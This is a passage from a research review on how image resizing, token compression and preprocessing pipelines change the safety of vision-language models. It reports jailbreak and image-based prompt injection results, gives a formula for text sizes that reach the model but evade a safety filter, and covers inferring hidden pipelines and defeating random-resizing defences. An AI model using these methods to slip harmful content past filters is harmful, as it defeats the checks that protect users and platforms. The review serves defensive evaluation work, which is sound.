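Two models that condense the whole image into a few learned tokens were safer than the original, with success rates of 46.8% and 32.0%. Wang and colleagues think this is because condensing mixes harmful and harmless content instead of isolating the harmful part. But such models need their own training, which could also explain some of the difference.

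Pruning by itself can increase refusals too. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) removed the visual tokens least aligned with the text, on the theory that these tokens are unfamiliar to the language model and disturb its safety training. Average refusals of harmful requests rose from 20.4% to 33.7% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 15.5% to 24.4% in LLaVA-OneVision. Removing the best-aligned tokens instead made Qwen less safe.

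This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, because Gu and colleagues measure alignment by attention from the text, and three of the methods that raised jailbreak success also use the text to decide which tokens to keep. The depth of pruning may explain part of the difference. Gu and colleagues found large gains only when they pruned in some middle layers, around layers 13 to 17 of 28 on one benchmark, by which point the text tokens have absorbed much of the useful visual information. FastV prunes after layer 2, and its effect on Qwen was inconsistent, with refusals falling from 19.0% to zero on one benchmark and rising from 8.5% to 29.8% on another. The two teams also used different models and pruning methods, so we can't tell from their results which factor matters most.

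Compression can even weaken some attacks. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues altered images to fool Qwen2.5-VL while it used all its image tokens, the model answered 20.5% of questions correctly on one benchmark. With FastV compressing the tokens from the same images, it answered 32.7% correctly, probably because FastV either discarded part of the alterations or changed the computation that the attack relied on. Developers cannot assume that compression makes a model safer or less safe without testing the specific method on that model.

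### Which deployed systems compress tokens this way

Fixed merging is common in released models, including Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3. These models don't rank patches before merging them, so an attacker cannot manipulate a ranking to change which patches are merged. The attacks above apply once someone adds a compressor that selects by content, as the researchers did in their experiments.

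There is only weak evidence that commercial services discard or merge visual tokens after encoding. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues write that practical systems have adopted attention-based compression, but they cite only two release notes for DeepSeek-V3.2, a text model. Its sparse attention is a related idea, since it selects which earlier tokens to use at each step, but it does not discard visual tokens. None of the attack studies tested a commercial service.

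The token counts that services report also don't show whether a model drops tokens after encoding. Vohra and Xu found that these counts match the vendors' resizing rules, but a service could charge for every token and still drop some inside the model. It is therefore unknown whether Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 is exposed to these attacks.

The risk is easier to establish for open models. VisionZip and FastV need no retraining, so a company that hosts Qwen or InternVL could add either one to save money and still offer the model under its usual name. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a system might also compress more when its servers are busy. The same image could then get a correct answer in a test run under light load and a wrong one under heavy load, and an engineer might not be able to reproduce the error later.

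## When the person, the safety filter and the model receive different images

An AI product often sends one upload through several pipelines. The user sees the original or a preview, a safety filter classifies one copy, and the model answers from another. If a sentence is legible in the model's copy but not in the filter's, a harmful request can get through even though each component handled its own copy correctly. Testing the components separately will not reveal this problem.

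Suppose a user uploads a 2,000 by 1,500 pixel screenshot with a line of text 20 pixels tall. A native-resolution model such as Qwen3.8-27B receives the text at almost exactly that height. The safety filter shrinks every image to 336 pixels wide, the input width of the older LLaVA-1.5. This scales the image by 336/2,000 = 0.168, so the text is about 3 pixels tall in the filter's copy. In Vohra and Xu's eye exam, models needed letters of roughly 4 to 6 pixels even on the smallest background, so the filter probably can't read the line.

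The same calculation gives the full range of sizes at risk. Write *s* for the factor by which a component shrinks the image and *r* for the smallest detail it can use, in pixels after shrinking. A detail *m* pixels tall in the original reaches the model but not the filter if

**r(model) / s(model) ≤ m < r(filter) / s(filter)**

If both components need 5 pixels, the range runs from 5 to about 30 pixels, which includes most of the text in an ordinary screenshot.

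### Who receives less

Harmful content can evade a filter that receives less than the model does. In the extreme case, the filter receives no image. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate video and sound, compares several filters on requests that combine text with pictures or video. Two of them, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, read only the text. Two newer image filters, SingGuard-4B and Shieldstral-1.0-3B, received the pictures but not the videos.

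When the model receives less than the filter, the filter may block an image because of a detail the model would never receive. This is usually a nuisance rather than a danger, though someone could exploit it to get other people's content blocked. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies attacks that make filters reject harmless images. The model may also miss something important in an image the filter approved. For example, a filter might correctly approve a photo of a bottle with a legible poison label, but the label might be unreadable in the version the model receives, and the model might describe the contents as safe to drink.

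The usual pattern can reverse when large shapes in an image form a hidden word, because a filter that receives a small version of the image may detect the word when a model that receives it at full size does not.

The person may see something different from both the filter and the model, as in the Trail of Bits demonstration. Text can also escape a person's notice without any resizing. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) coloured instructions to blend into the background of ordinary photographs, and GPT-4-turbo followed them in up to 64% of attempts. They did not test whether people noticed the text.

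### Documented input sizes of safety filters

Meta comes closest to matching its filters to its models. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter built from Llama 3.2 11B Vision that rescales each image into four chunks of 560 by 560 pixels. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, has the same vision encoder as the Llama 4 models. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* tells developers to send images to the filter at the same resolution and aspect ratio they use for Llama 4. The guide also recommends Llama Guard 4 as a replacement filter for the older Llama 3 models. This brings back a mismatch because the two generations cut images into different tiles.

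Google's *Safer and Multimodal* recommends ShieldGemma 2 as an input filter for any vision language model, whatever that model's resolution. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes the input as an image and a policy but gives no image size. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) presents NVIDIA's August 2026 filter, which, like ShieldGemma 2, is built on Gemma 3 4B. The paper's main text gives no input size either. Gemma 3 has a fixed 896 by 896 input, and an option to add crops of large images is off by default, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. Both filters therefore probably receive only one 896 by 896 image unless a developer turns the option on.

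Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) released *LlavaGuard*, a family of open filters with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* lists a related version built on Qwen2.5-VL, a native-resolution model.

| Filter | Image the filter receives | Models it guards | Image those models receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | four chunks of 560 × 560 | Llama 3.2 Vision and others | probably the same for Llama 3.2 |
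| Llama Guard 4 | tiles of 336 × 336 and an overview, maximum number not given | Llama 4, also Llama 3 | same encoder for Llama 4, larger tiles for Llama 3.2 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 896 × 896 (from its base model) | any | 896 × 896 for Gemma 3, up to 4000 × 3008 for a phone photo on Qwen3.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 896 × 896 (from its base model) | any | as for ShieldGemma 2 |
| LlavaGuard, Qwen version | near the image's own size (from its base model) | any | as for ShieldGemma 2 |
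| OpenAI omni-moderation | unknown, built on GPT-4o | any | varies |
| Amazon Rekognition, Google SafeSearch | unknown | any | varies |

The entries for the commercial services rely on *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026), which reports that OpenAI describes its moderation service as built on GPT-4o, while Amazon and Google publish too little to characterize theirs. OpenAI's description does not establish the input size, because the service could resize images before the model receives them. Outsiders cannot infer the input size from token counts, because these filters return only categories and scores.

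The next table applies the documented sizes to text 20 pixels tall, on the assumption that Llama Guard 3 Vision arranges its four chunks in a square and keeps the image's aspect ratio.

| Component | Text height, 2000 × 1500 image | Text height, 8000 × 6000 image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 px | 12 px |
| Claude, default setting | 20 px | 5.5 px |
| ShieldGemma 2, Nemotron 3.5 | 12 px | 3 px |
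| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 11 px | 3 px |
| Hypothetical filter, 336 px wide | 3 px | 1 px |

For the smaller image, the real filters do much better than the hypothetical one because they keep the text large enough to read. The Gemma-based filters do squeeze the image into a square, which makes the letters a quarter narrower. The mismatch becomes serious with very large images, especially if the model has a large token budget. None of these studies measured how often this mismatch lets a harmful image get past a filter.

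A filter that receives a large enough image may still not judge what it reads. According to Google's technical report *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the filter is not meant to assess harm that arises from combining a picture with overlaid text. Filters may also process only part of a longer input. Nemotron accepts one image at a time, so a developer has to submit a multi-page document page by page, and a message split across two pages may look harmless on each.

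### How text size affects injection

Low resolution can also protect a model by making instructions in an image unreadable to it. In the Cisco study *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (April 2026) rendered 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The table shows how often four models complied with the requests at different font sizes and as typed text.

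| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 px | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 px | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 px | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 20 px | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 px | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

Most of the increase came between 6 and 10 pixels. In a typical sans-serif font, capital letters are about 70% as tall as the font size, so capitals in an 8-pixel font are between 5 and 6 pixels tall. That is close to the size at which models began to read codes in the eye exam.

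These rates combine two probabilities:

**success rate = P(model reads the text) × P(model complies, given that it reads it)**

If the second probability does not depend on font size, dividing each rate by the model's highest rate gives a rough measure of legibility. At 6 pixels, GPT-4o and Claude reached about 5% of their highest rates, Mistral 20% and Qwen 50%. So a font size small enough to protect one model may not protect another. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025) gives separate evidence that reading text differs from obeying it. Every model tested could report the text in a picture, but only the larger ones followed it.

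The Cisco experiment made it easy for the models to comply. The typed prompt told them to follow the instructions in the image, and the team had turned off the vendors' guardrails for the three commercial models. The experiment therefore measured how models respond to harmful requests in image form, not whether hidden text can override a user's own request.

In a March 2026 study, Nagaraja and colleagues sent GPT-4-turbo photographs with embedded instructions and no typed request. The success rate rose from zero at a font scale of 0.10 to 10% at 0.20, 27% at 0.25 and 38% at 0.30. It was still rising at 0.30, the largest scale in that test, though they call 0.3 a threshold below which injection becomes unreliable. The same eight prompts had succeeded at least 90% of the time in an earlier test that allowed larger text. The scale is a multiplier that the paper doesn't convert to pixels, so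 other developers cannot use 0.3 as a limit.

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most realistic evidence, because the models also had a genuine question to answer. The researchers added a line of text to 100 scanned documents and asked each model a question about the document that was unrelated to the added text. An attack succeeded if the model used a software tool exactly as the attacker specified. With 8-pixel text, the success rate was 7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 5% for GPT-5.5, compared with 47% for both when the line filled the width of the page. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 76% at 8 pixels and 85% at full width.

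When the team lowered the contrast until the text's background nearly matched the page, the success rate fell to zero for Claude and GPT-5.5 but remained at 77% for Gemini, again the exception. Text that a person would probably overlook can therefore still control at least one widely used model.

Small or blurred text is not a dependable safeguard, even for models that usually can't read it. In a second Cisco study, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) reused the font-size results and then altered the pixels of 50 degraded images so that models could recognize their content again. With heavily blurred text, Claude's compliance rose from 0% to 28%. With 6-pixel text, the number of images GPT-4o could not read fell from 35 to 10, but it refused most of the requests it could now read and complied with only one. The researchers had chosen images that failed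 against both Claude and GPT-4o, so some of the rise from zero may be due to chance.

Low resolution can protect a model but make a safety filter less effective. Shrinking the 2000-pixel screenshot to 336 pixels may stop a model from following instructions in the 20-pixel text. But if a social media platform gives its filter the same small copy and publishes the original, readers will see a threat or slur that the filter missed.

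### Degrading images and extracting their text

Chen and colleagues tested seven simple defences on the images they had designed to trigger tool use. Two degrade the image, either by saving it as a low-quality JPEG or by halving its resolution and enlarging it again. Three use another model, GPT-5-mini, to extract the text, which the main model receives along with the image. The other two add warnings to the system prompt. The table shows the attack success rate under each defence.

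| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Low-quality JPEG | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Half resolution, then enlarged | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Extracted text, suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| All extracted text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |
| Prompt to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
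| Prompt to use only tools the user requested | 46% | 8% | 18% |

No defence brought the attack success rate close to zero for all three models. Halving the resolution worked very well for GPT-5.5 but poorly for Gemini, which is consistent with the font-size results. Marking all the extracted text as untrusted gave the most consistent protection. Removing suspected injections from the extracted text helped less, probably because the model still received the original image containing the instruction.

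An application could remove that route by sending the model only text. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest replacing the image with a cleaned description tailored to the user's question. The main model would then lose any layout or visual detail the description left out, and the model writing the description could be a target for injection. Text extraction also adds another pipeline, and if the extraction model shrinks the page more than the main model does, it may miss the small instruction it is supposed to find.

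Chen and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and redesigns the image to defeat it. In their main experiment, revising the text in response to the model's replies raised success from 6% to 47% for both Claude and GPT-5.5, so the defences would probably look weaker against an adaptive attacker. They also did not report how the defences affected answers to the users' own questions. Halving the resolution of a scanned contract, for example, could easily make its small print unreadable.

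### Giving every component the same image

The direct way to fix a mismatch is to resize the image once and use the result for the filter, the model and the user's preview. The shared image has to fit within the smallest input limit, or a component will shrink it again, so that limit determines how much detail is left for all three. With a Gemma-based filter, an 8000 by 6000 drone photo would shrink to 896 pixels on its longer side, and a 20-pixel car would be about 2 pixels wide instead of the 12 that Qwen3.8 would otherwise receive. This could prevent evasion but cause many more misses in images that nobody has manipulated.

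Alternatively, the filter could check the model's copy in tiles, which would give it more detail. Qwen3.8 would receive the drone photo at about 4704 by 3520 pixels. Covering that would take 24 tiles of 896 by 896 pixels, and adding an overview would bring the total to 25 checks. Singh and colleagues report that Nemotron takes 76 milliseconds to classify an image with text, so running the checks in sequence would take about 1.9 seconds. Running them in parallel would be faster but would require the same amount of computation.

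Tiling would also cause more false alarms. Nemotron wrongly flagged an average of 3% of harmless images across three benchmarks. If its errors on the 25 pieces were independent, it would flag at least one piece in 1 − 0.97²⁵ = 53% of harmless photos. Errors on pieces of the same photo are probably related, so the true figure would be lower, but a service would still have to adjust the filter's threshold. It could reserve tiling for images that the model receives at a much larger size than the filter does.

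The filter and the model can extract different information from the same pixels, because each encoder has its own patches and training. Using the same encoder for both, as Meta does with Llama Guard 4, removes much of this difference, but the two may then share blind spots, and an attack designed against the encoder alone could affect both. It may therefore be safer to give the filter everything the model receives plus another view, such as a heavily downscaled copy, than to make the two pipelines identical.

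A filter can also check the model's response, where image resolution matters less. In tests by Chi and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 92% of harmful responses but only 62% of harmful prompts. When they altered images slightly to deceive the filter, its miss rate rose from 21% to 70% for harmful prompts and from 6% to 22% for harmful responses. A response filter would not stop a platform from publishing a harmful picture, and it could miss a harmful tool call that looks routine, such as sending an email, unless it knows what the user asked for.

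## How far failures can be predicted from the pipeline

Anyone who knows how a service resizes images can calculate how many pixels a detail will keep. The evidence is strong that the pipeline determines which information a model loses. It is mixed on whether this loss predicts which answers will be wrong, and limited on how much knowing the pipeline helps someone attack a particular system.

### What the rules determine

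The information lost in resizing can mostly be calculated. Vohra and Xu correctly predicted the token count for all 6,447 photo requests that Gemini answered, as well as which photos OpenAI's default setting would reject. Shi and colleagues prove that enlarging a shrunken image, or drawing a grid over it, adds no information about the objects in it. Taking a new crop from the original image can add information that the shrunken copy lacks.

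Predictions of what a model will read are less exact. In the eye exam, Vohra and Xu sent a tenth of the images twice, and between 84% and 100% of the second readings matched the first. When a model gives different readings of the same image, no rule based on the pipeline can predict every answer.

### A size check before the call

Vohra and Xu turned the eye exam into a check that software can run before it calls a model. The check uses the image's size, the service's resizing rule and the smallest text the model can read to calculate whether a detail 16 pixels tall, the height of small but normal text, would stay readable. If so, the software sends the whole image. Otherwise it considers a higher resolution setting, four tiles and nine tiles, in that order, and picks the first that keeps the detail readable. If none does, it uses the two-step zoom.

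The table shows the share of the 601 photo questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Always whole photo | Size check decides | Always tiles (up to 3×3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2% | 59.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 72.4% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6% | 58.9% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 67.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6% | 65.6% | 65.7% |
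| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7% | 83.0% | 83.7% |

For Claude and Gemini, the check made almost no difference. It rated a 16-pixel detail as readable in nearly every photo, so at least 96% of the questions were sent with the whole photo. The rating was correct by the eye exam's standard, because these models can read text about 14 pixels tall even in an 8K photo, but that standard was wrong for these questions.

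The check worked much better for OpenAI's models because it flagged every photo the service would reject. Those failures are easy to predict because the model never receives the photo, so its abilities don't matter.

Vohra and Xu set two tests for the check, and it failed both. The first, which it failed for all six models, required it to come within 2 points of tiles, with 95% confidence, while using at most 60% of the tokens. Even for OpenAI's models, where it trailed tiles by less than a point on average, the uncertainty reached 2.7 to 3.5 points and the check used 86% of the tokens. The second required models to do worse on the flagged photos than on the rest when given whole photos. The check flagged at most 21 questions for Claude and Gemini, too few for a good test, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did better on the flagged ones.

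### Why a readable size is not enough

The eye exam's codes are sharp and clearly marked, and a size counts as readable if the model reads only half of the codes at that size. A question about a photo may require the model to find an object in a busy scene, separate it from similar ones and judge its colour or position.

V\*Bench, one of the three photo benchmarks, marks where each object is. The median object is 36 pixels across its shorter side, more than twice the check's 16 pixels. Tiles still raised Claude's and Gemini's accuracy on these questions by 8 to 18 points. Vohra and Xu conclude that a detail at the readable size is far too small for answering a question about an object.

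The rest of the image also affects the answer. Shi and colleagues kept the canvas and the number of tokens per target fixed while adding targets. Qwen3-VL found every target when there were two, but only 22% when there were 96. In another test, they packed eight tiles of a drawing into one request without changing the tokens per target. The share of symbols that GPT-5.6 found fell from 77% to 47%, although the typical packed request contained only four symbols. A size check would have given the same result for the separate and packed tiles.

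A model can also fail to use a detail it can read, as in 59.3% of the grid-switching errors that Lin and colleagues examined.

The guarantee that a safe split won't lower the expected share of objects found has a similar limit. Shi and colleagues prove that its two assumptions don't determine how much the split helps. Take any two values that satisfy

**0 ≤ share found in whole image ≤ share found in pieces ≤ 1**

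A model could meet both assumptions and produce exactly those values. We can therefore predict the direction of the effect from the pipeline, but we can only find out how large the effect is by testing the model.

Averages over many images are easier to predict than single answers. Tiling added about 17 points for both Claude models on photos that the service shrinks, compared with 12 for Haiku and 5 for Sonnet on photos it doesn't. Vohra and Xu calculate that tiling only the shrunken photos would recover over half of the total gain but still use over 90% of the tokens. Lowering the size check from 16 pixels to 8 recovered about half of the gain for Claude with about half the tokens, but only a quarter of the gain for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Shi and colleagues also found that splitting tended to help most where objects had the fewest tokens, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.64 across ten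 combinations of model and data. A developer can use the pipeline to decide which images need extra care, but the model may still answer wrongly about a detail that passes the size check.

### Inferring a hidden pipeline from answers

An attacker has to know a pipeline before exploiting it. Hu and colleagues worked out parts of several pipelines from the models' text answers alone, using the periodic counting failures described in "Where the patch grid falls". They inferred that Claude 3.7 encodes images at varying sizes with 14-pixel patches, and that GPT-4o resizes every image to 512 by 512 pixels and uses 16-pixel patches.

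GPT-4o's input size was harder to determine because the spacing of its failures showed only that the resized image was 32 patches wide, which fits both 512 pixels with 16-pixel patches and 448 pixels with 14-pixel patches. To choose between these sizes, the team resized test images to each in advance and checked which copies produced the same answers as the originals. When only one of the two copies produced the same answer as the original, it was the 512-pixel copy 320 times and the 448-pixel copy 109 times. The same method correctly identified InternVL3.5's published input size of 448 pixels.

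A full sweep of about 40 cell widths took 48,000 queries and some 10 million tokens. The team reports that 200 images per width, or about 8,000 queries, are enough to see the pattern and cost $10 to $50. The total cost was higher for GPT-4o because it needed sweeps on several canvas sizes as well as the comparison of candidates.

The inference assumes that the service doesn't crop the image and treats width and height alike. It can fail if the service chooses crops based on the content, processes images at several scales or resizes them at random. Hu and colleagues say the correct result in such cases is that the pipeline cannot be identified. Their method also doesn't identify the resampling algorithm, which Trail of Bits had to fingerprint separately for its image-scaling attacks.

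Classifiers can be much easier to probe. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) identified both the size and the resampling method of hidden resizing steps from the predicted labels. This took about 49 queries on average when the resizing was a common type and 632 when it could be any size from 200 to 800 pixels. The method used pairs of images so close to the boundary between two labels that almost any change in what the classifier received would flip the label of one image. A chatbot's free-text answers vary from run to run, which makes such a precise test harder.

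### What pipeline knowledge adds to an attack

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the inferred pipelines helped them attack a chosen model. They used *transfer attacks*, in which the attacker alters an image to deceive surrogate models, whose weights are available, and hopes that it also deceives the target. The surrogates were three public vision encoders. The researchers assigned a false category to each of 1,000 photographs, and an attack succeeded if the target model described the photo as showing that category. The alterations changed no colour value by more than 8 of 255 levels.

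For the pipeline-aware versions, the team searched for changes that would work after the target's preprocessing and fail after the other model's.

| Attack | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack (earlier method) | 36.3% | 7.8% |
| SSA-CWA (earlier method) | 42.3% | 9.1% |
| Hu and colleagues, no pipeline knowledge | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| Hu and colleagues, aimed at GPT-4o | 86.5% | 4.5% |
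| Hu and colleagues, aimed at Claude | 62.5% | 18.5% |

With 1,000 images, the gains of 8 points on GPT-4o and 5 points on Claude are unlikely to be chance. But most of the success on GPT-4o did not depend on knowing its pipeline. Success rates varied by 42 points among the three attacks that lacked this knowledge. The choice of surrogates and the image search method therefore seem to matter far more than knowing the pipeline, but the team did not vary the surrogates alone, so their separate contribution is unknown.

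The Claude results support this. Images aimed at Claude deceived GPT-4o more than three times as often as they deceived Claude, even though the search penalized success under GPT-4o's pipeline. If preprocessing had been the main obstacle, knowing Claude's pipeline should have raised the 13.5% by much more than 5 points. A likelier explanation is that GPT-4o's encoder represents images more like the surrogates do.

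The experiment also can't isolate the effect of pipeline knowledge, because the aimed attacks differ from the baseline both in simulating the target's resizing and in penalizing success on the other model. The penalty rules out images that would deceive both models, so pipeline knowledge without the penalty might raise the success rate on GPT-4o by more than 8 points. The penalty may also explain most of the drop on Claude from 13.5% to 4.5%.

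An image that deceives only one model could mislead investigators who examine it with another, though comparing the two models' descriptions would expose the difference. The experiment tested only whether two models, both now old, would describe ordinary photos falsely. Hu and colleagues did not test whether knowing the pipeline helps get harmful images past a safety filter or makes hidden instructions more effective.

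Knowing the pipeline matters more when an attacker refines an image through repeated queries to the target, because resizing erases many of the small changes and so wastes queries. Sitawarin and colleagues measured this on a classifier that shrinks images from 1,024 to 224 pixels with bilinear resampling. By a common measure of distance, one standard attack needed a total change of 25.5 when it ignored the resizing, but only 6.0 when it accounted for it. Without any resizing, it needed 3.6.

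### Keeping the pipeline secret

A vendor could hide its resizing rules, but probing can reveal at least some of them. Some attacks also don't require knowing the details of the pipeline. The large hidden shapes discussed earlier survive every resampling method, and Li, Zhang and colleagues' attack on token compression works without knowledge of the compressor.

Secrecy also makes honest use harder. Anthropic publishes the rule, so a developer can calculate what Claude receives. Google does not publish the sizes in pixels, so Gemini's users must rely on outside estimates. Hiding information that helps every user avoid missed details seems a poor trade when the likely gain for an attacker is a few points.

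A vendor should test its defences on the assumption that attackers may learn the secret. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that a convincing test should at least let the attacker query the model and know its design and training method.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that attackers can often approximate preprocessing because there are few common choices. It proposes encrypting each file's bytes with a secret key before the detector processes them. A secret key would be harder to guess than a resizing rule, but this method would be difficult to apply to images because encryption would scramble the shapes and colours that a vision encoder has learned to recognize.

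### Resizing images at random

Random resizing makes each result unpredictable even when the rule is public. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged 299-pixel images to a random size of up to 330 pixels and placed them at a random position on a 331-pixel canvas, which allowed 12,528 versions of each image. Four classifiers still correctly labelled 97.3% to 99.3% of the non-adversarial images that all four had labelled correctly without randomization.

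The randomization defence appeared very effective against attackers who ignored it. One strong attack reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0% without randomization but only to 96.9% with it. Randomization combined with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition, while adversarial training alone came 56th.

At about the same time, Guo and colleagues proposed several related defences, including random cropping and rescaling, JPEG compression and rebuilding the image from small patches of clean ones. Athalye and colleagues then defeated both teams' methods with attacks designed for them. An attacker doesn't have to guess which random version the classifier will receive, only to find an image that works on average. If *x* is the image, *t* a random transformation and *f* the score the attacker wants to raise, the direction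 of improvement is

**∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]**

Here E is the average over transformations and ∇ is the gradient, which gives the direction of steepest increase. The attacker can estimate the right-hand side by sampling a few versions at each step. Xie and colleagues had considered an attack on all possible versions computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times. Accuracy under the strongest of Guo and colleagues' defences also fell to 0%.

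Attackers often don't need to average over several random versions of an image at each step. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), a standard attack using one random version per step succeeded against random resizing every time. Over many steps, the attack covers enough of the variation.

They also identified a more basic problem. A useful model should give the same answer for every random version of an ordinary image:

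**F(t(x)) = F(x)**

Randomly changing an image provides no protection if the model gives the same answer to an attacked image with or without the changes. Gao and colleagues found that this defence weakened as they trained the classifier to tolerate the random changes. This could limit the defence's value for native-resolution models, which developers build to handle many image sizes.

All of these attackers had the classifier's weights. Randomness may be more useful for protecting commercial models, whose weights outsiders don't have. Sitawarin and colleagues cite research in which a little random noise hindered the query-based attacks of the time. Random resizing could also block the pipeline inference described above. Randomness would probably help less against transfer attacks. The baseline attack by Hu and colleagues already averaged over random crops and flips, and it deceived GPT-4o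 78.5% of the time without knowledge of the model's pipeline. Hu and colleagues recommend random preprocessing but did not test it.

Two 2026 studies tested randomness elsewhere in the pipeline and found small effects at best. Zhang, Liu and colleagues chose tokens partly at random, and Zhao and colleagues used random masking.

Random resizing would also create new errors. Xie and colleagues only enlarged images, but a service that already shrinks a photo to its token limit can only vary the size downwards. If Claude's service shrank the 8000 by 6000 drone photo by up to another tenth, the 20-pixel car would end up between 5.0 and 5.5 pixels wide, and the user could not know the exact width. Some of the random sizes would also change the token grid, which Lin and colleagues found can change answers to ordinary questions. A service could avoid both problems by randomizing only the copy its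 safety filter checks, but anyone who can resubmit a rejected image would then get another chance each time.

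## Whether safety evaluations should specify the preprocessing pipeline

Researchers and companies usually report a safety result as a property of a model, for example that an attack succeeded against it 30% of the time. A stricter view is that the result applies only to the model with the resizing, tiling and compression settings used in the test, and that testers must repeat the test when these settings change. Recording the settings takes a few lines in a report, but repeating a test takes time and money, so requiring testers to do so should depend on evidence that changing the settings can change the result.

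Some of the studies already discussed provide such evidence. Halving image resolution nearly stopped hidden instructions from working against GPT-5.5, discarding visual tokens made jailbreaks of LLaVA-1.5-7B more successful, and Li, Zhang and colleagues found failures that occur only after compression. Testing the model alone also gives little information about a safety filter that receives a smaller image.

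None of these studies used a safety test to compare the settings a vendor offers, such as Gemini's "low" and "ultra high". The case for retesting after a vendor changes its resizing rule is therefore partly inferred from experiments in which researchers resized the images themselves.

### A 19-point gap linked to padding

Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, examined why some pictures make models comply with harmful requests. They used 313 harmful prompts from a public test set and changed the pictures while keeping the harmful instruction the same. One attack they studied uses a collage of twelve panels, with parts of the request as text in three panels and distracting photos in the other nine.

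On Gemma-3-4B, the attack succeeded 60% of the time with the original collage and 41% of the time with one that a different routine built from the same pool of photos. The original routine pads each photo with white, while the other forces it into a square, so white pixels filled 84% of the first collage and 33% of the second. The two routines also resample the photos differently, so Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether the borders or the resampling caused the gap in success rates.

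Each prompt ran only once per collage, but the 95% confidence intervals (55% to 66% and 35% to 46%) do not overlap. The automatic judge is a larger source of doubt, because the success rates based on its scores differed from another judge's by up to 18 points in one condition. But the same judge scored both collages, so a constant bias would mostly cancel out in the comparison between them.

Gemma's own pipeline was the same in both cases because the researchers' software added the padding beforehand. The gap shows that the kinds of operations a pipeline performs can accompany a large change in a safety result, but not that the padding in any particular service does so. Claude, for instance, adds at most 27 pixels to an edge, far less than the white areas in the collage.

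A related test changed only the nine distracting photos. The attack succeeded on Gemma 41% of the time with sharp photos, 55% with heavily blurred photos and 73% with random noise in their place. A pipeline that shrinks the whole collage would also blur the harmful text, so it could raise or lower the success rate.

Such side effects can be as large as the effects researchers set out to measure. In the only comparison that Chen and colleagues could attribute to a single measured property, replacing pictures related to the request with unrelated ones lowered success on Qwen3-VL-8B by 12 points. The accidental difference in padding and resampling coincided with a 19-point difference in success on Gemma.

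### When the harmful text is missing or unreadable

The same study contains two experiments that its own authors rejected. Both seemed to show that collages with more panels are more dangerous.

| What varied | Success on Gemma-3-4B | Success on Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 or 12 panels, larger canvas each time | 16.0%, 19.5%, 61.7% | not reported |
| 1, 4 or 12 panels, fixed canvas | 2.9%, 6.1%, 45.7% | 0%, 0%, 20.9% |
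| 1, 3 or 9 different photos, always 12 panels | 46.0%, 46.0%, 45.4% | 18.5%, 20.8%, 22.0% |

In the first two experiments, the software pasted panels in order from a list of twelve, with the text panels last. Only the full collage contained the harmful text, so the number of panels and the presence of the text changed together. The third experiment kept the text panels in every picture and varied the number of different photos, not the number of panels. It found no significant effect, but whether the number of panels matters is still unknown.

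Resizing can create the same problem. If a pipeline makes harmful text too small to read, the attack fails, and the low success rate looks like good behaviour by the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, correct for this with a conditional rate:

**conditional success rate = successful attacks / (all attacks − attacks the model misread)**

Suppose a model misreads the text in 600 of 1,000 attacks, and 100 of the other 400 succeed. The ordinary success rate is 10%, but the conditional rate, which counts only attacks the model read correctly, is 25%. If a new pipeline makes all the text readable and the model complies with readable text as often as before, the ordinary rate will rise to 25% without any change to the model.

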